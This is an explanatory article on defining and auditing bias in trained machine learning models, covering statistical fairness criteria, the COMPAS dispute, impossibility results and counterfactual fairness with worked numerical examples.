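# Causal and statistical approaches to bias in trained machine learning models

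## Bias in a trained model and two ways to define it

A trained machine learning model is a fixed function. It takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a passage of text, and returns a number or a choice. Apart from any built-in randomness, the same input produces the same output until someone changes the model. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use these models to sort people. A model's developer, a buyer who sees only its outputs, or an outside auditor who checks it for a regulator or the public may want to know whether it is biased against a group.

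*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) distinguishes three meanings of "bias." In everyday use, it means prejudice for or against a group in a way people usually consider unfair. In computer science, it can mean systematically prejudiced output caused by faulty assumptions in the learning process, often in how people collected or measured the data. It can also mean a kind of adjustable weight in a neural network, which is unrelated to groups of people. Research on the first two meanings has produced two families of definition. Statistical definitions compare rates between groups, such as how often a model accepts or misjudges their members. Causal definitions depend on whether belonging to a group changed the result, and through what pathway. The same model can pass a test from one family and fail a test from the other, so people using different definitions can correctly reach different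 conclusions about whether it is biased.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

A lender, for example, might use inputs such as income and credit history to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome: 1 if the applicant repays, 0 if not. A learning algorithm uses past cases with known labels to build a function that returns a score, an estimate of the chance that Y is 1. The lender applies a threshold to the score to get a yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that people suspect decisions wrongly depend on. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is 1. If 80 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men repay, the base rates are 80% and 70%.

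The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, it is one half, which produces the fewest errors. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. If the score s is an accurate probability of repayment and the profit on a good loan is 1, the expected gain from lending is s and the expected loss is 6 × (1 − s), so lending is profitable on average only when s is above 6/7, or about 86%.

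The label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It is only a record, and a model that predicts it well can still do harm if the label is a poor measure of what matters. Carey and Wu describe a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a health-risk tool applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool used a patient's predicted health-care cost as a measure of how sick the patient was likely to be. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so less was generally spent on them. They made up 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra help, and correcting the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%.

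A model can be biased even if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. A single website visit is weak evidence of someone's sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together can predict it well. *Classification* explains that an algorithm trained without the column for sex can learn essentially the same function from the remaining columns as it would have with that column.

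### What a table can settle

An auditor can compute any of the usual statistical definitions based on yes-or-no predictions from a table with one row per person and columns for attribute, label and prediction. If each column has only two values, the auditor needs only the number of people with each of the eight combinations. Demographic parity, for instance, means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, so checking it does not require the label. Carey and Wu list this simplicity as an advantage of statistical measures, which usually need no assumptions about the distribution of the data.

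New York City law requires a measure of this type. Local Law 144, a case study in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The audit must report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with impact ratios, which divide one group's rate by that of the most favoured group, but the law does not require anyone to explain what caused a gap.

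A causal definition does need such an explanation, and the table cannot provide it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who stop people in the street and search them for drugs. Suppose that, among those stopped, members of one race carry drugs more often. Race may affect drug carrying, for example through economic status. Or race and drug carrying may be unrelated in the population, but the police stop members of one race on slight grounds and members of the other only on strong signs of drug carrying. The people stopped on strong signs will then carry drugs more often because of how the police chose them. The police records could look identical in both cases, so more records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

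### Causal graphs

A structural causal model expresses the explanation as a set of equations, one for each variable, that specify how the variable's value depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. A causal graph leaves out the equations and shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An arrow means only that one variable may directly influence another. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) stresses that leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence.

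A mediator lies on a causal path from the attribute to the outcome. A confounder influences both the outcome and who has the attribute, and so creates an association between them that is not an effect of the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim use this distinction to sort the variables behind COMPAS, a score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict re-offending. Non-white people were 9 percentage points more likely to receive a high-risk classification. Prior offences, juvenile offences and the degree of the charge are possible mediators, since race may have influenced them. Age and sex are treated as confounders because they may be associated with race in the county's data but were not caused by it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same template of attribute, confounders, mediators and outcome to current language models.

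An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets only its effects change. In the equations, the analyst deletes whatever normally determines the variable and writes in the chosen value; the notation is do(A = a). This differs from looking up the people who already have that value. Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small linear model, which in simplified notation is

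A = bZ + U₁

Y = cA + dZ + U₂

Here Z is a confounder, U₁ and U₂ are background factors, and all three are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. An intervention that raises A by one unit raises Y by c. But people whose recorded values of A differ by one unit also tend to differ in Z, so their average values of Y differ by c + bd/(1 + b²). With b = d = 1 and c = 0, the average difference in Y is one half, although A has no effect on Y.

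A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same person if one variable had been different and the background factors had stayed the same. Averages over interventions can completely miss these individual effects. In another example from Loftus and colleagues, the background factor is a fair coin flip for each person. On heads, people with A = 1 get a yes and people with A = 0 get a no; on tails, the results are reversed. Half of the people get a yes whether A is set to 1 or 0 for everyone, so the intervention has no average effect, even though each person would have had the opposite result with the other value of A.

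This sensitivity to individual cases requires assumptions about counterfactuals. Nobody can observe the same person with both values of A, and different sets of equations can give the same predictions for every intervention but different counterfactuals. Loftus and colleagues accept that the assumptions needed to choose between these sets are generally untestable, but defend stating them because critics can then challenge them.

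With a trained model, at least part of the causal graph can be tested by experiment. Anyone who can run the model can change an input and see whether the output changes, which tests the link from that input to the prediction. Querying the model cannot test the links among the inputs, such as whether an applicant's sex affected the subject she chose to study.

### Two invented admission tables

Two invented cases show how widely the families of definition can differ. In each, 100 men and 100 women apply to a university that uses a trained model to decide admissions, and each applicant chooses department E or department H. The causal graph has an arrow from sex to department and another from department to admission. The question is whether it also has an arrow directly from sex to admission. Both cases are free of confounding, meaning that no other factor influences both sex and admission,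 or both department choice and admission. The applicants' other qualities are distributed the same way across both sexes and both departments.

Table 1: equal rates inside each department, unequal rates overall

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| H | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

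Table 2: unequal rates inside department E, equal rates overall

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| H | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 28 (28%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

In Table 1 the university admits men at nearly twice the rate of women, so the model fails demographic parity badly. But within each department, E and H, women and men have the same chance of admission. The gap comes entirely from where people apply. In Table 2 the overall rates match, so the model satisfies demographic parity exactly, although a woman applying to E is half as likely to be admitted as a man. The overall rates match despite this because most of the women applied to the department that is easier to get into and most of the men applied to the harder one.

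Table 1 resembles graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied, although individual departments admitted the two sexes at roughly similar rates. More of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Plečko and Bareinboim describe two imaginary versions of the university that both have a 14-point gap, so we cannot distinguish them by the gap alone. In one, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to apply to the sciences, and science applicants are 70 points more likely to be admitted, which produces the gap (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). In the other, department has no effect on admission, and being male directly adds 14 points to an applicant's chance of getting in.

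A column for department would separate them, but only under the assumption about confounding. Suppose the 20 women who applied to E in Table 1 were much better qualified than the 80 men. The table would be the same, but the equal admission rates of 60% would then be evidence that women need better qualifications than men for the model to admit them. Even if the assumption holds, whether the pattern in Table 1 is acceptable is a value judgement. The original Berkeley study concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward more crowded and less well-funded fields, and someone who objects to that may reasonably object to Table 1 too.

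### Access to a model and ways of changing it

An audit depends heavily on what the auditor can see. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and independent third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds groups of users, and *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) focuses on civil society groups and academics who have little money to spend on queries.

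With black-box access, the weakest kind of access to a trained model, an auditor can choose inputs and see outputs. Some providers also reveal scores or the probabilities of different outputs, and *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies this setting. Fine-tuning access lets the auditor train the model further. Access to the weights, the numbers that determine the model's function, lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model. An auditor can separately ask for the training data, the training procedure or the architecture without its weights, but Cen and Alur regard none of these as a substitute for the trained model, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently.

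They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, and that full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, put more emphasis on what outputs alone leave out, and argue that access to weights, code, data and documentation allows far more scrutiny. For the definitions of bias at issue here, the kind of access matters as much as the amount. An auditor with predictions but no record of anyone's race cannot compare racial groups, and New York's rules forbid using inferred race or sex instead. Weights do not supply the missing records. They also cannot show how race or sex shaped the inputs, which is a fact about society, though documents on how the developer gathered the data may offer some clues.

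Access to a model also limits how someone can reduce its bias. A buyer who receives only scores can change the outputs without retraining the model, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. This is called post-processing. *Classification* notes that it works on any model and is often the only option for someone with no control over training. A common objection is that it uses group membership openly. Someone with the weights, or with fine-tuning access, can instead train the existing model further on chosen examples, such as copies of texts with "he" and "she" swapped. Retraining from scratch gives the most freedom, because the developer can alter the data or build a fairness requirement into the learning process, and it can yield the most useful model that meets the requirement. But it requires the original data and the training pipeline, which buyers and outside auditors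 seldom have.

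## Statistical criteria of fairness

The common statistical criteria differ in which members of each group an auditor compares: all of them, only those with the same outcome, or only those who received the same prediction. Each comparison addresses a different complaint about unfairness.

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that receives a positive prediction. The condition after the bar limits which people are counted. Ŷ ⊥ A means that the prediction and the attribute are independent, so knowing someone's group gives no information about their prediction. Ŷ ⊥ A | Y means that the same independence holds among people with the same label.

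### Five criteria

Demographic parity holds nothing fixed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), or Ŷ ⊥ A

Demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups, addresses the complaint that one group gets too few of the loans, jobs or places. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two reasons for rejecting it. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect forecast whenever base rates differ. If 80% of women and 70% of men will repay, a lender who identified exactly those people and lent only to them would violate demographic parity.

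Equalized odds holds the label fixed:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

Equalized odds compares groups' true positive rates when y = 1 and their false positive rates when y = 0. A model that predicts every outcome correctly always satisfies it. People who behaved the same way may object if their group fares worse, as when a lender rejects reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another.

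Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalized odds that concerns people with a positive label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1), or Ŷ ⊥ A | Y = 1

Hardt and colleagues intend equal opportunity for cases where the positive label is the desirable one. In lending, for example, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, but it does not constrain the chances of people who would default.

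Predictive parity holds the positive prediction fixed and looks at what happened afterwards:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1), or Y ⊥ A | Ŷ = 1

The quantity on each side is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are correct. The complaint is that a positive prediction is weaker evidence about members of one group than about members of another.

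Calibration within groups extends that idea from verdicts to scores. For every score s and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, which implies Y ⊥ A | S

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration within groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Some researchers use a weaker version, which requires the share of positive labels at each score to be the same in every group but not to equal the score.

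Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, although the two criteria are similar. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.9, everyone in another scores 0.6, and both scores are accurate. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone gets a positive prediction, but it is correct for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, attributes the difference to how scores are distributed within each group.

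### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, the re-offending score used in Broward County. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants and checked who was arrested again within two years. The positive label here is a bad outcome, a new arrest, so a false positive is a defendant labelled high-risk who is not arrested again in that time.

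ProPublica's *Machine Bias* argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk and white defendants low-risk. The first version of Chouldechova's paper (2016), which counts scores above 4 as high-risk, gives a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rates, the shares of re-arrested people whom the tool had labelled low-risk, were 28% and 48%, respectively.

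Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) supported this. Among those predicted to re-offend, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, finding it well calibrated by race and accusing ProPublica of faulty statistics.

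ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because they divided by different totals. ProPublica took the people with no new arrest and calculated what share the tool had called high-risk. Northpointe took the people the tool had called high-risk and calculated what share had a new arrest. A defendant who is not arrested again has reason to care about the first figure, and a judge deciding how much weight to give a high-risk label needs the second.

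Chouldechova found that the gap in false positive rates persisted at cutoffs higher than ProPublica's, including the cutoff of 7 that some critics preferred. Among defendants who did not re-offend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

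Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mishandled a cutoff on screening dates, which inflated the two-year re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement over COMPAS follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN have a positive label. Write FNR for the false negative rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The model correctly flags

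TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

of those people. By definition PPV = TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives, and rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people with a negative label. Substituting for FP and then for TP, N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, it flags 400 of the 500 positives. These make up 80% of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 positives and 40 of the 800 negatives, a false positive rate of 0.05. People with a negative label are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, even though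 the positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in both.

If two groups have different base rates but equal positive predictive value (PPV), they cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless PPV is 1, meaning there are no false positives. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants.

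Someone still has to choose which quantity should differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, while keeping PPV at the white value of 59%, would raise the Black false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Allowing PPV to differ slightly, for instance by using separate thresholds for each group, permits a much wider range of error rates. She also considered a hypothetical sentencing rule that gives all high-risk defendants one fixed penalty and all low-risk defendants a shorter one. Among people who do not re-offend, the racial gap in average penalty is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a gap of 22 percentage points and a high-risk label that added a year, Black defendants who do not re-offend would receive penalties about 80 days longer on average than white defendants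 who do not re-offend.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without reference to any threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people with a positive label, and equal average scores across groups for people with a negative label. They showed that a score can meet all three only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

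A short calculation shows why. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals the group's base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with a positive label and x that of people with a negative label. Then

p = py + (1 − p)x, or x = p(1 + x − y)

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when 1 + x − y = 0, which gives x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone with a positive label then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

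When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them in this case, but it doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem, in which a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

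### People, coins and rooms

The theorems do not settle which criteria matter. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of them are not necessary for fairness. If he is right, there may be no dilemma. He considers eleven criteria from the literature, including demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, equal PPV and calibration within groups. He is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group membership.

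A criterion is necessary for fairness only if every fair algorithm satisfies it, so a single fair algorithm that violates it shows that it is not necessary.

He then describes an algorithm he considers perfectly fair. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to room A or room B. The algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if the score is above one half. It ignores the rooms, which have no influence on the coins, and no other method can be expected to predict better.

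His last premise is that this algorithm can violate ten of the eleven criteria at once. In his example, room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. For simplicity, he assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
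| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The two rooms have equal base rates, so unequal base rates cannot explain the violations. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have odds closer to even, which makes their flips harder to predict. Only calibration is guaranteed, since a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. He allows that violating one may still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can be used to make an unfair decision.

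Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the conclusion about coins but deny that it applies to tools like COMPAS. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, and someone could in principle establish it by tossing the coin many times. No one can measure a defendant's chance of re-offending through repeated trials, so a re-offending score has to rely on what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record with one that also uses the records of people of the same age and sex. They argue that the second practice goes against a duty to treat people as individuals. Other considerations can outweigh this duty, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is spread proportionately between groups, which might require a criterion such as equalized odds.

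This reply shows that equalized odds could still be necessary for predictions based on other people's data, not that it is, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion is right. Hedden also has a second version of his case that weakens the reply. In this version, real people are given a well-calibrated score for re-offending or default and sent to the two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between rooms, yet nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. This version still lacks a group like race, which, as Hedden acknowledges, has been a basis of oppression and affects people's features and behaviour. The coin example therefore does not refute the view that equalized odds is necessary for groups of that kind.

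Other critics question the special place that Hedden gives to calibration. He defends it on the ground that a score should have the same evidential value whatever a person's group. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In one of Hu's examples, people of different races, ages and sexes all have a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. The score is calibrated by race and by age, but the true rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For Emily, a white woman aged 20, the rate among people who match her on all three characteristics is 70%. Calibration by race does not determine which of these figures her 8 stands for. A developer cannot solve this by calibrating for every possible group, because only a perfect predictor would pass. If a predictor makes any errors, someone could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

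Hu's objection defeats the claim that calibration by race ensures that a score means the same for any two individuals. Calibration could still be used to check whether a tool systematically overstates one group's risk, and Hu accepts that the criterion might have some other justification. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness, since people do not regard a lack of it as unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

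Benjamin Eva, whose argument Hu discusses, proposed a different criterion called base rate tracking, which requires that any difference between groups in average score be justified by a corresponding difference in their base rates. Eva describes an insurance score that treats old drivers too harshly at one risk level and too leniently at another. Because these errors offset each other, Eva concludes that the score is fair to old drivers despite being miscalibrated. Hu points out that the offset does not help an old driver with good credit whose risk the score exaggerates.

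Calibration can also conflict with the common demand that a model ignore group membership. In a variation by Hedden, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all coins in room B 30% of the time. Scores can be calibrated within each room only if they are based on the room. Hedden would keep calibration and let the model use group membership.

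### Biased labels

Every criterion above except demographic parity depends on the label being accurate. The COMPAS data record arrests, but the outcome of interest is crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not re-offending probably did re-offend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the measured error rates can be misleading.

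In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who re-offend. Police arrest 300 of the re-offenders in group 1 and 100 in group 2. A model flags 300 of the 400 re-offenders in each group, and its flags do not affect who is arrested.

| People the model flags | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Among those arrested | 225 of 300 (75%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Among those not arrested | 210 of 700 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) |
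| Among those who did not re-offend | 135 of 600 (22.5%) | 45 of 600 (7.5%) |

An auditor who uses arrest as the label finds equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the model satisfies equalized odds. In reality, people in group 1 who commit no crime are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group 2. Predictive parity would mislead the auditor in a different way. Measured by arrests, the PPV is 52% in group 1 and 22% in group 2, which suggests that a flag is weaker evidence in group 2. Measured by crimes, the PPV is 69% and 87%, so a flag is stronger evidence in group 2.

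The recorded base rates are also wrong, at 30% and 10% instead of 40% in both groups. A difference in base rates, which brings the criteria into conflict, may therefore partly reflect how the authorities collected the labels. An auditor cannot discover this from the table of arrests and predictions and needs outside evidence, such as surveys of victims or, for the health-risk tool that used cost as a measure of sickness, direct measurements of patients' health.

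### Two worlds with the same data

Even with accurate labels, all five criteria are limited because they are "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of the label, the attribute and the prediction or score (how often each combination of their values occurs). Hardt and colleagues, who use this term, constructed two scenarios with different causal structures but the same joint distribution, so an oblivious criterion gives the same result in both.

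In both worlds, A is 1 or −1, each for half the population, and Y is 1 for someone who repays a loan and −1 for someone who defaults. In the first world, 88% of the group with A = 1 repay, compared with 12% of the other group. A person's financial record, X, is Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, so it is related to the group only through repayment. The best possible score, A + X, raises or lowers a person's rating according to their group, which Hardt and colleagues liken to "profiling."

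In the second world, group membership influences income (W), and repayment depends on income alone. The best possible score is W, which does not use group membership directly, and using W does not seem directly discriminatory.

The numbers are chosen so that W has the same distribution within each group as A + X. The chance of repayment also takes the same form. In the first world, knowing the group adds 2A to the log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting), and knowing the record adds 2X. The log-odds are therefore 2(A + X), so with S standing for the best score,

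P(Y = 1 | S) = 1/(1 + e^(−2S))

In the second world, the same formula with S = W gives the chance of repayment. A table of labels, groups and best scores would therefore look the same in both worlds, and any criterion computed from it would give the same result.

The best score violates equalized odds in both worlds, and the correction in both is to subtract A. In the first world, this leaves X, a score that does not depend on group membership. In the second, it leaves W − A, so two people with the same income receive different scores if they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination."

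Adding the features to the table does not help much, because W can equal A + X for every person, so a single table containing all of them is consistent with either set of causal arrows. A statistical criterion can be enough under some causal assumptions, but those assumptions must come from knowledge of how income, records and repayment arise.

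## Counterfactual fairness

Hardt and colleagues' two lending worlds produce the same table, so distinguishing them requires a causal model. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses such a model to define fairness for one person at a time. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with background factors unchanged.

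Let X stand for a person's recorded features other than A, and let Ŷ(A←a) be the prediction that person would receive after an intervention that sets A to a. A model is counterfactually fair if, for all features x, all groups a and a′ and every possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual features and actual group. The equation therefore compares two versions of one person, while demographic parity and equalized odds compare different people. It uses probabilities because the recorded features may not fully determine the background factors.

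The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from their features and group.
2. Change the attribute to the other group.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, ending with the prediction, while keeping the background factors as inferred.

Suppose a test score is X = U − 10A, where U is a background factor and being in group A = 1 lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, perhaps through worse schooling. A model accepts applicants who score 65 or more. It rejects an applicant with A = 1 who scores 60, and whose U is therefore 60 + 10 = 70. With A = 0, the same applicant would have scored 70 and been accepted. The model is not counterfactually fair, although it does not use A as an input. Group membership determines the result for everyone whose U is at least 65 but below 75.

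A second model could undo the 10-point loss by accepting anyone for whom X + 10A is at least 65. The two models give different results on an attribute-swap test, which changes A in the input but not the score.

| Case | Accept if X ≥ 65 | Accept if X + 10A ≥ 65 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant (A = 1, X = 60) | Reject | Accept |
| Only A swapped in the input (A = 0, X = 60) | Reject | Reject |
| The counterfactual applicant (A = 0, X = 70) | Accept | Accept |

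The first model passes the swap test but fails counterfactual fairness, and the second does the reverse. The second model also treats two applicants who both score 60 differently if they belong to different groups, which some people would call discrimination. Kusner and colleagues answer that people who share a score but not a group have different background factors. Here one applicant has U = 70 and the other has U = 60, so neither applicant's outcome shows what the other's would have been in a different group.

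Counterfactual fairness counts every causal route from the attribute to the prediction. In the first of the two invented admission tables, the model treats women and men alike within each department. It still fails the definition if some women would have applied to the easier department and been admitted had they been men. Kusner and colleagues also give a variant that exempts routes people judge acceptable.

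### Leaving the attribute out

Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer that sets prices by predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race.

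In a linear example, suppose an insurer predicts accident risk Y = U from a preference for red cars X = A + U, where A represents race, and A and U are independent with variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from X alone is X/2, which changes by half a unit when A changes by one unit and so violates counterfactual fairness. The best linear prediction from X and A together is X − A, which equals U. This prediction does not change with race, so the insurer satisfies the definition by including race in the model.

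Adding the attribute as an input helps only when the attribute has no effect on the label. If race also raised accident risk, so that Y = U + A, the best prediction from the same two inputs would be U + A, which changes with race. This prediction would be perfect. Perfect predictions always satisfy equalized odds, but they fail counterfactual fairness whenever the attribute affects the label.

### Three levels of assumption

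A model is guaranteed to be counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find such variables, each requiring stronger assumptions than the one before.

At Level 1, the developer uses only recorded features that the attribute does not influence. The developer must know which features the attribute influences, but does not need equations. The difficulty is that race or sex may influence nearly everything in a person's record.

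At Level 2, the developer assumes that an unrecorded background factor, such as knowledge, helps produce the recorded features. The equations are probabilistic, so the features give only a probability distribution for the factor, and the model predicts from that distribution.

At Level 3, the developer assumes that the features and group exactly determine the background factors. A common form is the additive error model, in which each feature is a function of its causes plus an error term. The developer subtracts the part that the causes explain and predicts from the remainder. The test-score example is a Level 3 model in which the remainder is U = X + 10A.

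Kusner and colleagues applied these ideas to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier college grades and entrance exam scores. They believed that race and sex influenced both academic measures, which left no features to use at Level 1. At Level 2 they inferred each student's "knowledge", assumed to be independent of race and sex. At Level 3 they predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, and kept the prediction errors.

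| Predictor | What it uses | Error on new students |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Grades and exam score with the estimated effects of race and sex removed | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better. The loss of accuracy, which Kusner and colleagues call small, looks larger when compared with a predictor that gives everyone the same grade. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) reports that comparison for 20,412 students from the same survey. The constant predictor had an error of 0.952 and the full predictor 0.896. Two counterfactually fair predictors, built with the causal model that the paper assumed to be true,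 had errors of 0.932 and 0.929, so they kept only 36% and 41% of the full predictor's improvement over the constant one.

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true, used it to simulate students with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of the Full and Unaware models. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model had only a weak link from sex to grades and exam scores. The experiment cannot show that the causal model is right, since the same model supplied the counterfactual students. Kusner and colleagues defend this approach as the usual way to assess causal methods in machine learning.

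The survey also covers only people who had already entered law school, and such selection can distort a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a law school applicant has a disability that halves their study time. Anyone who reaches the applicant pool despite this is probably exceptional, but a causal model might predict that they would have been an average applicant without the disability.

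Silva replies that a sensible causal model can assume that nobody would score worse without the disability. Under this assumption, a disabled applicant must rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score, provided the predictor rises with both a person's score with the disability and their score without it. This guarantee is weak because it allows a tie. A model fitted only to people who overcame the obstacle could estimate almost no effect of the disability and so give almost no credit for it.

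### A fair prediction in an unfair world

Counterfactual fairness does not require a model to be accurate. Silva notes that a coin flip satisfies it. The definition also does not specify which attributes should be protected. A model can satisfy it while using a cause of a protected attribute, such as the race of a person's mother, unless the user protects that cause too, which Kusner and colleagues think users usually should.

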